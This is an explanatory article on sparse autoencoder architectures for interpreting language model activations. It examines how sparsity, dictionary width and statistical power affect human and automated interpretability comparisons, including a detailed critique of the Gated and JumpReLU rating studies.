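# Sparsity, dictionary width and statistical power in interpretability comparisons between sparse autoencoder architectures

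## Sparse autoencoders, their settings and how people rate them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the activation vector. The individual entries of that vector, called neurons, are often hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An SAE rewrites the activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction will correspond to one recognisable thing. Each unit of the dictionary, with its own direction and activation, is called a latent (many papers say "feature"). One latent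 in the same study fired mostly on Arabic script.

Researchers have since proposed a series of new SAE architectures, and they tend to claim that the new SAE reconstructs activations more accurately at the same sparsity and that its latents are no harder to understand. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, reported that Gated SAEs are "similarly interpretable" to the older kind. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used the same phrase to describe JumpReLU SAEs. Both groups had asked people to rate latents. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, did not collect such ratings and inferred comparable interpretability because their design was similar to an earlier one.

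Human ratings can show that two SAE architectures are "similarly interpretable" only if the SAEs had the same settings in every other respect and the rated latents were representative of their dictionaries. Even then, a finding of "similar" is informative only if the study was large enough to detect a difference worth caring about.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, the encoder computes $M$ latent activations and the decoder turns them back into an approximation of $x$:

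$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The dictionary width $M$ is the number of latents, including any that never fire, and is much larger than $n$. The expression inside the brackets gives each latent a pre-activation, a raw score for how well the input matches that latent. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of these scores to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the latents' directions, so $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions of the latents that fired.

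Training adjusts the weights over billions of tokens to minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x))+\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S$ is a sparsity penalty, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. The last term is optional, but some architectures need it to train parts that would otherwise receive no useful signal. At a fixed width, an SAE that uses fewer latents per token generally reconstructs the activation less accurately.

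Bricken and colleagues used the L1 norm for $S$, which is the sum of the latent activations. A count of active latents would be closer to what researchers want, but it gives no gradient to train on. The L1 norm penalises the size of activations as well as their number, so it pushes them below their correct values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this in the Gated paper with a single latent whose correct value is 1 and a coefficient of $\lambda=1$. The loss is then $(1-f)^2+f$, which is lowest at $f=1/2$. Researchers call this effect shrinkage, and much of the later work on architectures is an attempt to remove it.

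### How each architecture selects the latents that fire

In a **ReLU** SAE, a latent is active whenever its pre-activation is above zero. The experimenter can influence the number of active latents only through $\lambda$, typically by training several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ and measuring how many latents are active in each.

A **Gated** SAE separates two steps that the ReLU encoder combines. A gate determines whether a latent is active, and a second path estimates how strongly it activates. Sparsity still depends on $\lambda$, but the L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the estimates directly. An auxiliary reconstruction term trains the gate.

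**TopK** autoencoders replace the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps the $K$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter fixes the number of active latents by choosing $K$ (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*).

**BatchTopK** keeps the $B\times K$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ tokens, so tokens have $K$ active latents on average, but the number varies from token to token. Bussmann and colleagues saw some tokens with one active latent and others with more than 80. After training, they replace this selection with a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches. An input's activations then no longer depend on the other inputs in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

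**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold. Pre-activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the actual number of active latents. Since that number changes in steps and has no ordinary gradient, training estimates one from pre-activations close to the threshold. The experimenter again controls sparsity through $\lambda$, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in the JumpReLU paper, also describe a penalty that directly targets a chosen number of active latents.

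A Gated SAE with shared encoder weights is mathematically a JumpReLU SAE trained with a different loss, so "architecture" here means the activation rule together with the loss.

A toy case shows the rules side by side. Take an SAE with eight latents and two tokens. Token A produces the pre-activations 2.1, 0.1, −0.8, 1.4, 0.6, −0.2, 0.3 and −1.5 for latents 1 to 8. Token B produces −0.4, 0.9, −1.1, −0.3, 0.2, −0.6, −0.9 and −0.5. (The numbers are illustrative, and real SAEs of different architectures would learn different weights and so have different pre-activations.)

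| Rule | Active on token A | Active on token B | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 | 2, 5 | 3.5 |
| TopK, $K=2$ | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, $K=2$, both tokens in one batch | 1, 4, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.7 for latent 5 and 0.5 for the others | 1, 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

### L0, activation frequency, dead latents and fidelity

The last column of the table is **L0**, the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

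**Activation frequency** looks at the same events from the side of the latent: it is the share of tokens on which a given latent fires. In the ReLU row, latents 2 and 5 have a frequency of 100%, latents 1, 4 and 7 have 50%, and the remaining three have zero. These frequencies add up to 3.5, which is the L0, and they always do:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i=L_0,\qquad \bar{p}=\frac{L_0}{M}$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of latent $i$. An SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 75 therefore has an average frequency of about 0.06%, or one token in 1,750. Anyone who knows L0 and width knows the average frequency. They do not know how widely the frequencies spread around it, and two SAEs with the same average can look very different in that respect.

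A **dead latent** is one that almost never fires, but the cut-off varies between papers. The JumpReLU paper counts a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in 10 million. Gao and colleagues count it as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which applies a BatchTopK SAE outside language models, counts it as dead if it does not fire during one full pass through the training data. Counts of dead latents from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

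**Reconstruction fidelity** is how well $\hat{x}$ can stand in for $x$. The simplest measure is the squared error, usually divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. A more practical test is to replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the running language model and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises. Some papers convert that rise into a percentage called "loss recovered", where 0% corresponds to replacing the activation with zeros and 100% to leaving the model unchanged. This percentage can make an SAE look better than it is, because zeroing out a layer may damage the model so much that almost any reconstruction does better. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but with it in place, GPT-4's prediction loss was what they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

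### How a person rates a latent

In the usual procedure, experimenters pick latents at random from each SAE and collect passages of text on which each latent fires, with the active tokens highlighted. A rater sees the latents from all the SAEs in shuffled order, without knowing which architecture each came from. For each latent, the rater tries to write an explanation that covers the passages, then answers whether the latent is interpretable (Yes, Maybe or No). A latent that never fires has no passages to rate, so the ratings describe only the latents that fire.

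A latent's rating depends heavily on which passages the rater sees. For the Arabic latent, Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which it fired strongly, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. A rater who saw only the strongest examples would easily answer Yes, while one who saw examples from the whole range might hesitate. The two main human studies differ in this respect. Raters in the Gated study had to explain the highest-activating examples in particular, while raters in the JumpReLU study saw examples from the full range and judged whether the latent was "mostly monosemantic", meaning that it responds mostly to one thing.

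Showing raters every activation can also reveal which architecture they are rating. When Anthropic's interpretability team compared standard, Gated and TopK SAEs in informal notes of June 2024, they hid the weakest activations because Gated and TopK latents have recognisably different patterns in that range, and the raters could have guessed the architecture. This kept the raters blind to the architecture, but the ratings did not cover weak activations.

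Automated scoring replaces human judgement with a prediction test. A language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes a short explanation. In a second call, a language model sees the explanation but not the true activations, and predicts where, or how strongly, the latent fires. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, or the share of correct guesses in simpler versions of the task. This test can be run on thousands of latents, but it measures something slightly different from a person's Yes, because a poor explanation lowers the score of a clear latent. The score can also be too generous to an overly broad explanation. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation that covers every "stop" still scores well. Paulo and Belrose (2026) avoid written explanations in *Evaluating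 SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. Their evaluator sees five passages and has to find the one on which the latent does not fire. People found it 64% of the time over 105 latents, compared with 20% for guessing, and a language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83.

Agreement figures like this one depend on what task the people did. In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), three annotators repeated the automated explain-and-predict task on 30 latents from a BatchTopK SAE and a modified version of it, and their predictions matched the language model's 97.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the language model does the prediction task the way people do. But the annotators did not rate the latents Yes, Maybe or No, so the check doesn't show whether people would call a latent with a high prediction score interpretable.

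### Settings, outcomes and what it means to equalise them

Some of the quantities above are settings, which experimenters choose before or during training: the width, the number of training tokens, the language model and layer, and the target L0. Others, including fidelity, the number of dead latents and the spread of activation frequencies, are outcomes, which result from training the architecture with those settings. An SAE's operating point is the L0, width, fidelity and training budget at which researchers compare it.

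L0 is harder to classify. It is a setting in TopK SAEs, but in ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs it results from training at a given $\lambda$, and the experimenter has to search for the $\lambda$ that gives the desired value. It still belongs with the settings because, with enough searching, an experimenter can bring it close to any reasonable target, but the search can stop too early. Bussmann and colleagues criticise the JumpReLU paper for comparing SAEs of significantly different sparsity, because it used whichever of its trained SAEs were closest to each desired L0.

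Both the settings and the architecture of a sparse autoencoder affect its results. Using the same ReLU design, Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the loss with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072. In Anthropic's comparison of architectures, a Gated SAE with an L0 of 37 had 4,998 latents that fired on more than one token in 1,000, compared with 360 in a standard SAE with an L0 of 38. The notes are preliminary and the team had put less work into tuning the newer designs, but such a large gap at nearly equal L0 is hard to attribute to sparsity.

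Equalising a setting affects a comparison differently from equalising an outcome. Statisticians would describe the difference in terms of confounders and mediators. A confounder influences the result and also differs between the groups for some reason other than the treatment. A mediator is something the treatment changes that in turn affects the result. Here the treatment is the architecture and the result is the interpretability rating.

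The number of training tokens can easily confound a comparison. Bricken and colleagues found that more training data made latents subjectively "sharper" and more interpretable, so if one architecture were trained on twice as much data, that might explain its better ratings. Training both SAEs on the same number of tokens removes the problem. *Gated Sparse Autoencoders* shows that it is not always possible to equalise every setting at once. A Gated SAE needs up to 50% more compute to train than a ReLU SAE of the same width, so the researchers gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents in the reconstruction benchmarks, which equalised the compute but left the widths unequal. Equalising most settings is not enough either. *CE-Bench* (2025) compared 36 SAEs from six architectural families on one layer of one model, all with a width of 65,000, and its automated interpretability scores still varied with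 sparsity.

Activation frequency is a mediator if the architecture changes how often latents fire and frequency in turn affects how people rate them. Suppose, with numbers exaggerated for illustration, that 10% of the latents in an old SAE fire frequently and that 40% do in a new one. People answer Yes to 70% of the old SAE's rare latents and 40% of its frequent ones. For the new SAE, both figures are five points higher, at 75% and 45%. If a study samples latents at random from each dictionary, the new SAE scores four points lower overall, with 63% Yes against 67%. If the study instead rates equal numbers of rare and frequent latents from each, the new SAE scores five points higher, with 60% against 55%.

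Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that an adjustment of this kind can bias an estimate in any direction, so it can exaggerate a difference as well as hide one. In their simulated example, higher education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total, but adjusting for smoking, which education reduces, inflates the estimate to 13 percentage points. They count matching and restriction as forms of adjustment, so choosing which latents to rate can have the same effect as adding a term to a regression.

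Whether a comparison equalises an outcome in this way depends on how the latents are sampled. For example, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sampled 25 latents per SAE, spread over four bands of activation frequency, and had language models rate them. If the bands have the same boundaries for every SAE, this design equalises activation frequency, which is itself an outcome. If each SAE has its own boundaries, set so that a quarter of its latents fall in each band, the sample represents that SAE evenly and the difference in frequencies stays in the comparison.

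Both answers in the made-up example are correct. Someone who plans to open latents at random from the new SAE will find fewer that make sense, so the four-point loss is the right figure for them. The five-point gain applies to someone who wants to know whether the new encoder yields clearer latents among those that fire equally often. A variable's role can also change with the question. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, explains this for risk factors that affect one another. If a researcher asks whether frequent latents are harder to interpret, frequency is the treatment and architecture is a confounder that has to be held fixed.

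## What the two main human rating studies did and found

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran both of the main studies in which people rated latents from competing architectures. The first, published in April 2024, compared Gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs, which the researchers call baseline SAEs. The second, published in July 2024, compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs. The researchers found the architectures "similarly interpretable" both times, but the two studies differed in how the ratings were analysed and which settings were held equal across architectures.

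Both studies used SAEs that reconstruct activations at one of three sites in the language model: the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. Each layer of a transformer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, the running vector that one layer passes to the next. An architecture that does well at one site won't necessarily do well at another.

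### How the Gated study collected its ratings

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used SAEs trained on two open language models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. The SAEs covered three sites per layer in five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma, giving 15 and 12 combinations of layer and site. Five raters each judged one Gated latent and one baseline latent for every Pythia combination, for a total of 150 latents. Seven raters judged 192 Gemma latents. Six of them rated one latent of each type per combination, and the seventh rated two of each, supplying 48 of the 192 ratings.

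All the raters had either written the paper or were colleagues who had interpreted SAE latents before. They were skilled at the task, but some had a stake in the result, so the blinding was important. Raters were blinded to each latent's architecture, layer and site. The blinding was slightly weaker for the Gemma attention SAEs, because a debugging problem meant that raters judged them in a separate batch and knew which site those latents came from.

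For each latent, the rater opened a dashboard showing a histogram of its activations, the tokens it makes the model more or less likely to produce, and passages from the full range of activation strengths. Because the question was mainly about the strongest examples, the rater could still answer Yes for a latent whose strongest activations had a clear meaning but whose weak ones did not.

### The overall result

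The researchers scored No as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2. They then matched each Gated latent with a baseline latent that the same person had rated from the same model, layer and site. This gave 171 pairs, 75 for Pythia and 96 for Gemma. A strict rater or a difficult layer lowers both scores in a pair, so subtracting one from the other removes most of that influence. The two latents are otherwise unrelated because each is drawn at random from its own dictionary, so one might respond to legal language and the other to closing brackets.

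The researchers used a one-sided Wilcoxon-Pratt signed-rank test to check whether Gated latents scored higher. Suppose, as an invented example, that five pairs have differences of 0, 0, +1, −1 and +2. The test ranks these by size, ignoring the sign and giving tied values the average of their ranks, so the ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 5. It then discards the zeros and adds up the ranks of the positive differences, here 3.5 + 5 = 8.5. The p-value is the probability of a total at least that high if every remaining difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, which in this example is 3 in 8. Pratt's version includes the zeros in the ranking, while the ordinary Wilcoxon test drops them first. This affects the result when many pairs have a difference of zero, which can easily happen with only three possible answers.

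The researchers also estimated the average difference and used a bootstrap to calculate a 90% confidence interval for it. They resampled the data many times, recalculated the average each time and took the middle 90% of the results, with a correction for bias and skew. The table gives their estimates for the whole study and for each model and site. The numbers of pairs follow from the study's design.

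| Ratings included | Pairs | Mean difference (Gated minus baseline) | Confidence interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 171 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 75 | not given | −0.07 to 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-7B | 96 | not given | −0.04 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| MLP outputs | 57 | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs | 57 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | 57 | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

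A mean difference of 0.13 is equivalent to moving 13 in every 100 Gated latents up one step, from No to Maybe or from Maybe to Yes. The p-value of 0.060 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and a two-sided test, which would also count evidence that Gated latents are worse, would roughly double it. Results for the two models were very similar, and a further test found no sign that the Gated advantage differed between them (p = 0.95).

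A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two architectures are equal. The interval is more useful here, since it allows Gated latents to be at most very slightly worse on average and up to a quarter of a point better. The preprint's summary that Gated latents are "at least comparable" fits these numbers better than its abstract's "similarly interpretable". The choice of phrase makes no difference to someone deciding whether to switch to Gated SAEs, but it matters to someone asking whether the architecture affects interpretability at all, because the data are compatible with both no effect and a modest improvement.

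### The difference at MLP outputs

A breakdown by site, given in an appendix, shows that the overall difference of 0.13 comes from MLP outputs. Gated latents scored 0.40 higher than baseline latents there and almost the same at the other two sites. With 57 pairs per site, these averages correspond to total advantages of about 23 points at MLP outputs, 3 at attention outputs and −4 in the residual stream, or 22 points over all 171 pairs. Without the MLP outputs, the average difference would be about −0.01.

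Testing three sites separately gives three chances to find a difference by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For the MLP result this gives 0.003 × 3 = 0.009, well below 0.05. Making the test two-sided doubles this to 0.018. Keeping the test one-sided but also counting the overall test and the two per-model tests, for six in total, gives 0.018 too. Correcting for all 19 tests in the appendix would raise the p-value above 0.05, to 0.057, but most of those tests concern other matters, such as whether raters or layers differed.

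There is weaker evidence that the effect of architecture on interpretability differs between sites. A Friedman test, which compares several matched groups at once, gave p = 0.047 for the Gated-minus-baseline differences. The raw scores did not vary significantly by site (p = 0.92), so MLP latents were no easier to interpret in general.

If the MLP effect is real, "similarly interpretable" is a fair description of the other two sites but not of MLP outputs. The overall average then depends on how the ratings were divided among the sites. Each site received a third of them, so the average reflects only about a third of the MLP effect. If the researchers had rated only MLP outputs, they would have had grounds to report an improvement. If they had rated only the residual stream, they would have reported a slight and statistically insignificant disadvantage.

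The true effect at MLP outputs may well be below 0.40, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too large. The Gated and baseline SAEs at that site may also have differed in sparsity or another setting that affects ratings. The researchers don't explain the pattern, and nobody else can rule out such a difference without knowing which SAEs the raters saw.

Layers mattered less to the comparison. In Gemma-7B, raw scores differed between layers (p = 0.003), which is a good reason to match pairs by layer, but the Gated advantage did not (p = 0.64). In Pythia-2.8B, there was no detectable difference between layers in raw scores (p = 0.57) and a borderline one in the Gated advantage (p = 0.05). There were also some signs that raters judged differently from one another.

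### Which SAEs the raters saw

The researchers trained several SAEs of each type at each layer and site, using different sparsity coefficients. The preprint does not give L0 values for the SAEs used in the rating study. The later conference version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, includes tables of the trained SAEs' L0, width and fidelity, but does not identify which ones the rating study used.

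For the residual stream at layer 6 of Gemma-7B, the candidates in the tables are baseline SAEs with an L0 between 10.5 and 69.2, and Gated SAEs with an L0 between 2.2 and 801. The two SAEs the raters saw may therefore have had nearly the same sparsity or very different sparsity.

Even a careful choice of which SAEs to compare would have involved a compromise between matching sparsity and matching fidelity. At the MLP output of layer 20 in Gemma-7B, a baseline SAE with an L0 of 24.5 recovers 82.7% of the loss, while a Gated SAE with nearly the same L0, 24.4, recovers 87.8%. The baseline SAE closest to the Gated one in fidelity recovers 87.2%, but its L0 is 56.8, so it uses more than twice as many latents per token. A researcher could defend either pairing, but the results would answer different questions about the architectures.

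The tables are more informative about width. All the Gemma-7B baseline SAEs in them have 196,608 latents and all the Gated ones have 131,072. Most of the Pythia SAEs follow the same 3:2 ratio, some of them at a quarter of the size. The exceptions are the attention output and the residual stream at layer 16, where the researchers list two widths for each architecture. If the raters saw SAEs from these tables, the baseline dictionary was 50% larger in at least 25 of the 27 combinations of model, layer and site. (A passage on training details gives the two widths the other way round, but the tables and the caption of the main figure agree with each other.)

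These are the wider baselines from the reconstruction benchmarks. Neither version of the paper indicates that the researchers trained separate equal-width SAEs on these two models for the raters, so the rating study probably compared architectures at equal training compute but unequal width.

The conference version contains two other changes that could confuse a reader. The caption of its ratings chart labels the interval from 0 to 0.26 as 95%, while the main text, like the preprint, labels it as 90%. The text describes a 90% analysis, and a 95% interval would have extended below zero. The p-value for a steady trend in raw scores across Gemma's layers also changed, from 0.37 to 0.037. In both versions the researchers describe the differences between layers as "nonmonotone", meaning that scores did not simply rise or fall with depth, which fits 0.37 better. Neither discrepancy affects the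 estimated difference between architectures.

### The JumpReLU study

In the second study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a newer model, Gemma 2 9B, and controlled the SAEs' settings more closely. Every SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. The study covered three architectures (JumpReLU, Gated and TopK), three layers (9, 20 and 31) and the same three sites. For each of the 27 combinations, the researchers selected the trained SAEs with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150, for a total of 81 SAEs.

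Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, again without knowing where it came from. This gave 405 ratings, or 135 per architecture. Each architecture had 45 ratings at each sparsity level and 45 at each site. Five of each SAE's 131,000 latents were rated. The raters' question covered a latent's whole range of activations and was stricter than the one in the Gated study.

The researchers concluded that all three architectures had similar rating distributions. They charted the share of Yes, Maybe and No answers for each architecture, with an interval around each share. To calculate the interval for an answer, they counted each rating as either that answer or not, and took the 2.5th to 97.5th percentiles of a binomial distribution with the observed share as its probability. For example, if 81 of an architecture's 135 latents received a Yes, the share would be 60% and the interval would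 run from about 52% to 68%.

These intervals describe the uncertainty in each share but do not directly measure the uncertainty in the difference between two architectures. The researchers report neither an estimate of that difference nor a significance test. The calculation also treats the 135 ratings as independent draws with the same chance of a Yes, although they come from five people, nine combinations of layer and site, and three levels of sparsity.

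The written results compare the architectures only overall, although the design would have supported a more sensitive analysis. Each rater judged one latent from each of the three architectures for every layer, site and sparsity target. The ratings therefore form 135 matched sets of three, and the researchers could have compared scores within each set, as they had in the Gated study. This would have produced an estimated difference with an interval, which readers could compare with the 0.13 from the earlier work. It could also have shown whether the architectures differed only at certain sites or sparsity levels.

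The researchers trained Gated SAEs with two different losses and do not state which kind the raters saw. This could matter because about 40% of the latents at layer 20 were dead under the original loss, a problem the modified loss avoided. The researchers also do not list the actual L0 of the 81 SAEs. The automated scores in the same paper cover five or six sparsity levels for each architecture, layer and site, so the closest available SAE may have had an L0 quite far from the target. Bussmann and colleagues' complaint about unequal sparsity applies to this kind of selection.

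The second study included no ReLU SAE, so it could not show whether the first study's MLP result would hold up. The two studies also cannot be combined into a ranking, because Gated SAEs are the only architecture they share, and the model, width, training data and raters' question all differed. Using them to compare how interpretable people find JumpReLU and ReLU latents requires assuming that the Gated SAEs in both studies were equivalent, and there is little reason to think they were.

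### What each study held equal

The table sets out which settings and outcomes were the same for the architectures within each study.

| | Gated study | JumpReLU study |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Unknown for the rated SAEs | Approximately equal, at targets of 20, 75 and 150 |
| Width | Probably unequal, with 50% more latents in most baselines | Equal, at about 131,000 |
| Training tokens | Equal, at about 1.6 billion for Pythia and 1.2 billion for Gemma | Equal, at 8 billion |
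| Training compute | Roughly equal if the baselines were wider | Unequal, since Gated and TopK SAEs cost more to train at the same width |
| Reconstruction fidelity | Unknown for the rated SAEs | Not equalised |
| Activation frequency | Not equalised | Not equalised, though the averages should be close |
| Layer | Equal, by pairing | Equal, by design |
| Site | Equal, by pairing | Equal, by design |
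| Rater | Equal, by pairing | Equal, since each person rated every SAE |

The token counts for the Gated study are its batch size of 4,096 multiplied by the number of training steps. The average activation frequency of an SAE's latents is L0 divided by width, and these averages should be close in the JumpReLU study. In the Gated study, a baseline SAE with the same L0 as its Gated counterpart and 50% more latents would have an average frequency one third lower.

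In both studies, no architecture had an easier set of layers or more generous raters. However, the Gated study's 0.13 result could include the effect of a difference in width, and perhaps in L0, as well as the effect of architecture. Those differences could have raised or lowered the Gated SAEs' ratings. The JumpReLU study comes much closer to isolating the effect of architecture, but its published analysis is too coarse to give the size of any difference.

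At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs. Equal ratings at equal L0 therefore show what the researchers set out to show, that the better reconstruction came without a visible loss of interpretability. The ratings do not show how the architectures would compare at equal reconstruction fidelity, where the JumpReLU SAE could be sparser.

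### Human ratings since 2024

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no human comparison of SAE architectures with a larger sample. Recent papers still use human judgments of latents, but mostly to check an automated score. *From Input to Output* (2026), which did not compare architectures, had two researchers with SAE experience rate the same 40 latents on a five-point scale, without seeing the automated scores or each other's answers. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as a pass for both the people and the automated system, and the system agreed with one person on 38 latents and with the other on 37.

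*C²R* included a user study of 30 latents from two kinds of SAE at five levels of L0, or three per kind at each level if they were divided evenly. The researchers used the annotators' work to validate the automated judge, whose scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the human-derived ones, and compared the two kinds of SAE using only the judge's scores.

Larger comparisons now use only automated scores. In *CE-Bench*, TopK and p-anneal SAEs (a ReLU variant whose sparsity penalty changes during training) consistently scored highest. Human raters have not confirmed that ranking. Of the two main human studies, only the JumpReLU study included TopK SAEs, and it found no clear advantage for them.

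## How the sparsity level changes the comparison

The JumpReLU study rated latents at three levels of sparsity but compared the architectures only on the pooled ratings. Several experiments suggest that L0 affects some architectures differently from others, so pooling may hide differences that appear only at certain sparsity levels. They also suggest that L0 influences whether a latent can represent a single concept.

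Papers on new architectures usually plot reconstruction error against L0 as if every point on the curve were equally valid. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that many of those points are wrong. They say that a language model has some typical number of concepts active at once, and that an SAE using far fewer or far more latents per token learns directions that blend several concepts.

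### Why L0 affects what a latent represents

Suppose a language model represents "French" and "poetry" as perpendicular vectors of length 1, and adds them when a text is about both. An SAE has one latent for each concept, but only one latent may fire per token. French is present alone on 40% of tokens, both concepts are present on another 40%, and the rest contain neither. On the tokens with both, the French latent fires and the reconstruction leaves out poetry, which gives a squared error of 1. The average squared error over all tokens is therefore 0.4.

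Now tilt the French latent towards poetry, mixing the two directions in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4. The error on the French-only tokens rises from 0 to 0.31, but on the tokens with both it falls from 1 to 0.08. The average drops to about 0.15. Training minimises the average error, so it tilts the latent. If two latents could fire at once, the untilted pair would reconstruct every token exactly and tilting would bring no benefit. (The concept names are illustrative, but the numbers come from a worked example in *Sparse but Wrong*.)

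To see whether this happens in practice, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. Their smallest data set had five concepts, each represented by a direction perpendicular to the others. Each concept was present 40% of the time, so the average number present was two, which they call the true L0. One concept tended to occur together with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated to one another.

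A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, to rule out a bad starting point as the cause of a bad result. Training still moved away from the correct solution, and the four latents each picked up part of the shared concept. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount of the shared concept, and when there was no correlation, there was no mixing. The mixing grew as L0 fell further, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true concepts.

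Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. The researchers' example is a latent for French poetry that includes a small negative component for Harry Potter.

They also prove that a limit below the true L0 makes the correct solution unstable, for any number of concepts. The proof covers a simplified SAE without bias terms, in which concepts that compete for a place on the same token always mix positively. In the trained SAEs, however, uncorrelated concepts stayed separate and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. This is probably because a trained SAE has a bias term, which can supply the average amount of a missing concept and leave only the correlated part for the latents to pick up. The experiments are therefore a better guide than the proof to which concepts will mix.

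An L0 that is too high instead lets the SAE use several mixed latents where one would be enough. On a token about French alone, it can combine a latent for "French plus poetry" with one for "French minus poetry". The poetry cancels out, and the reconstruction is as good as with a single latent for French. A lower L0 would discourage such combinations because they use an extra latent.

Both problems also appeared in a larger data set with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned the true concepts. When the SAE's L0 was 5, every latent was a blend, and the latents for the most common concepts were the worst affected. When it was 18, some latents were blends but many were still correct. In this setting, at least, an L0 that was too low damaged more latents than one that was too high.

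On the same data set, the usual way of comparing architectures, by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, would reject the correct SAE. An SAE built by hand from the 50 correct directions and limited to an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE with the same L0 and blended latents had an error of 2.73. When a new architecture reconstructs activations better at a low L0, it may have found better latents, or it may just be blending concepts more efficiently.

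### Finding a suitable L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a symptom of blending. If many latents have absorbed part of the same concept, their directions become more alike. The researchers measure this with the average similarity between all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(W_i,W_j)\right|$$

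Here $W_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $M$ is the dictionary width. Two perpendicular latents have a similarity of 0. If each absorbs a component of 0.3 from the same third direction, their similarity rises to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. To find a suitable L0, a researcher trains SAEs at a range of L0 values, calculates $c_{\text{dec}}$ for each and looks for the minimum. On the artificial data, the minimum was at or close to the true L0.

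The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with results on a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept, such as a topic, from only a few latents. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best at about the same L0. They estimated the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b at around 200 to 250. Most of the openly available SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

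The agreement between the two measures is encouraging, but it doesn't identify a single correct L0. For one layer of Gemma-2-2b, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and its minimum was within that range rather than at the bend where probing performance peaked. The researchers regard $c_{\text{dec}}$ as more useful for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than for choosing an exact one. The best L0 also depends on dictionary width. When they gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 artificial concepts, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, and some blending remained even at that L0.

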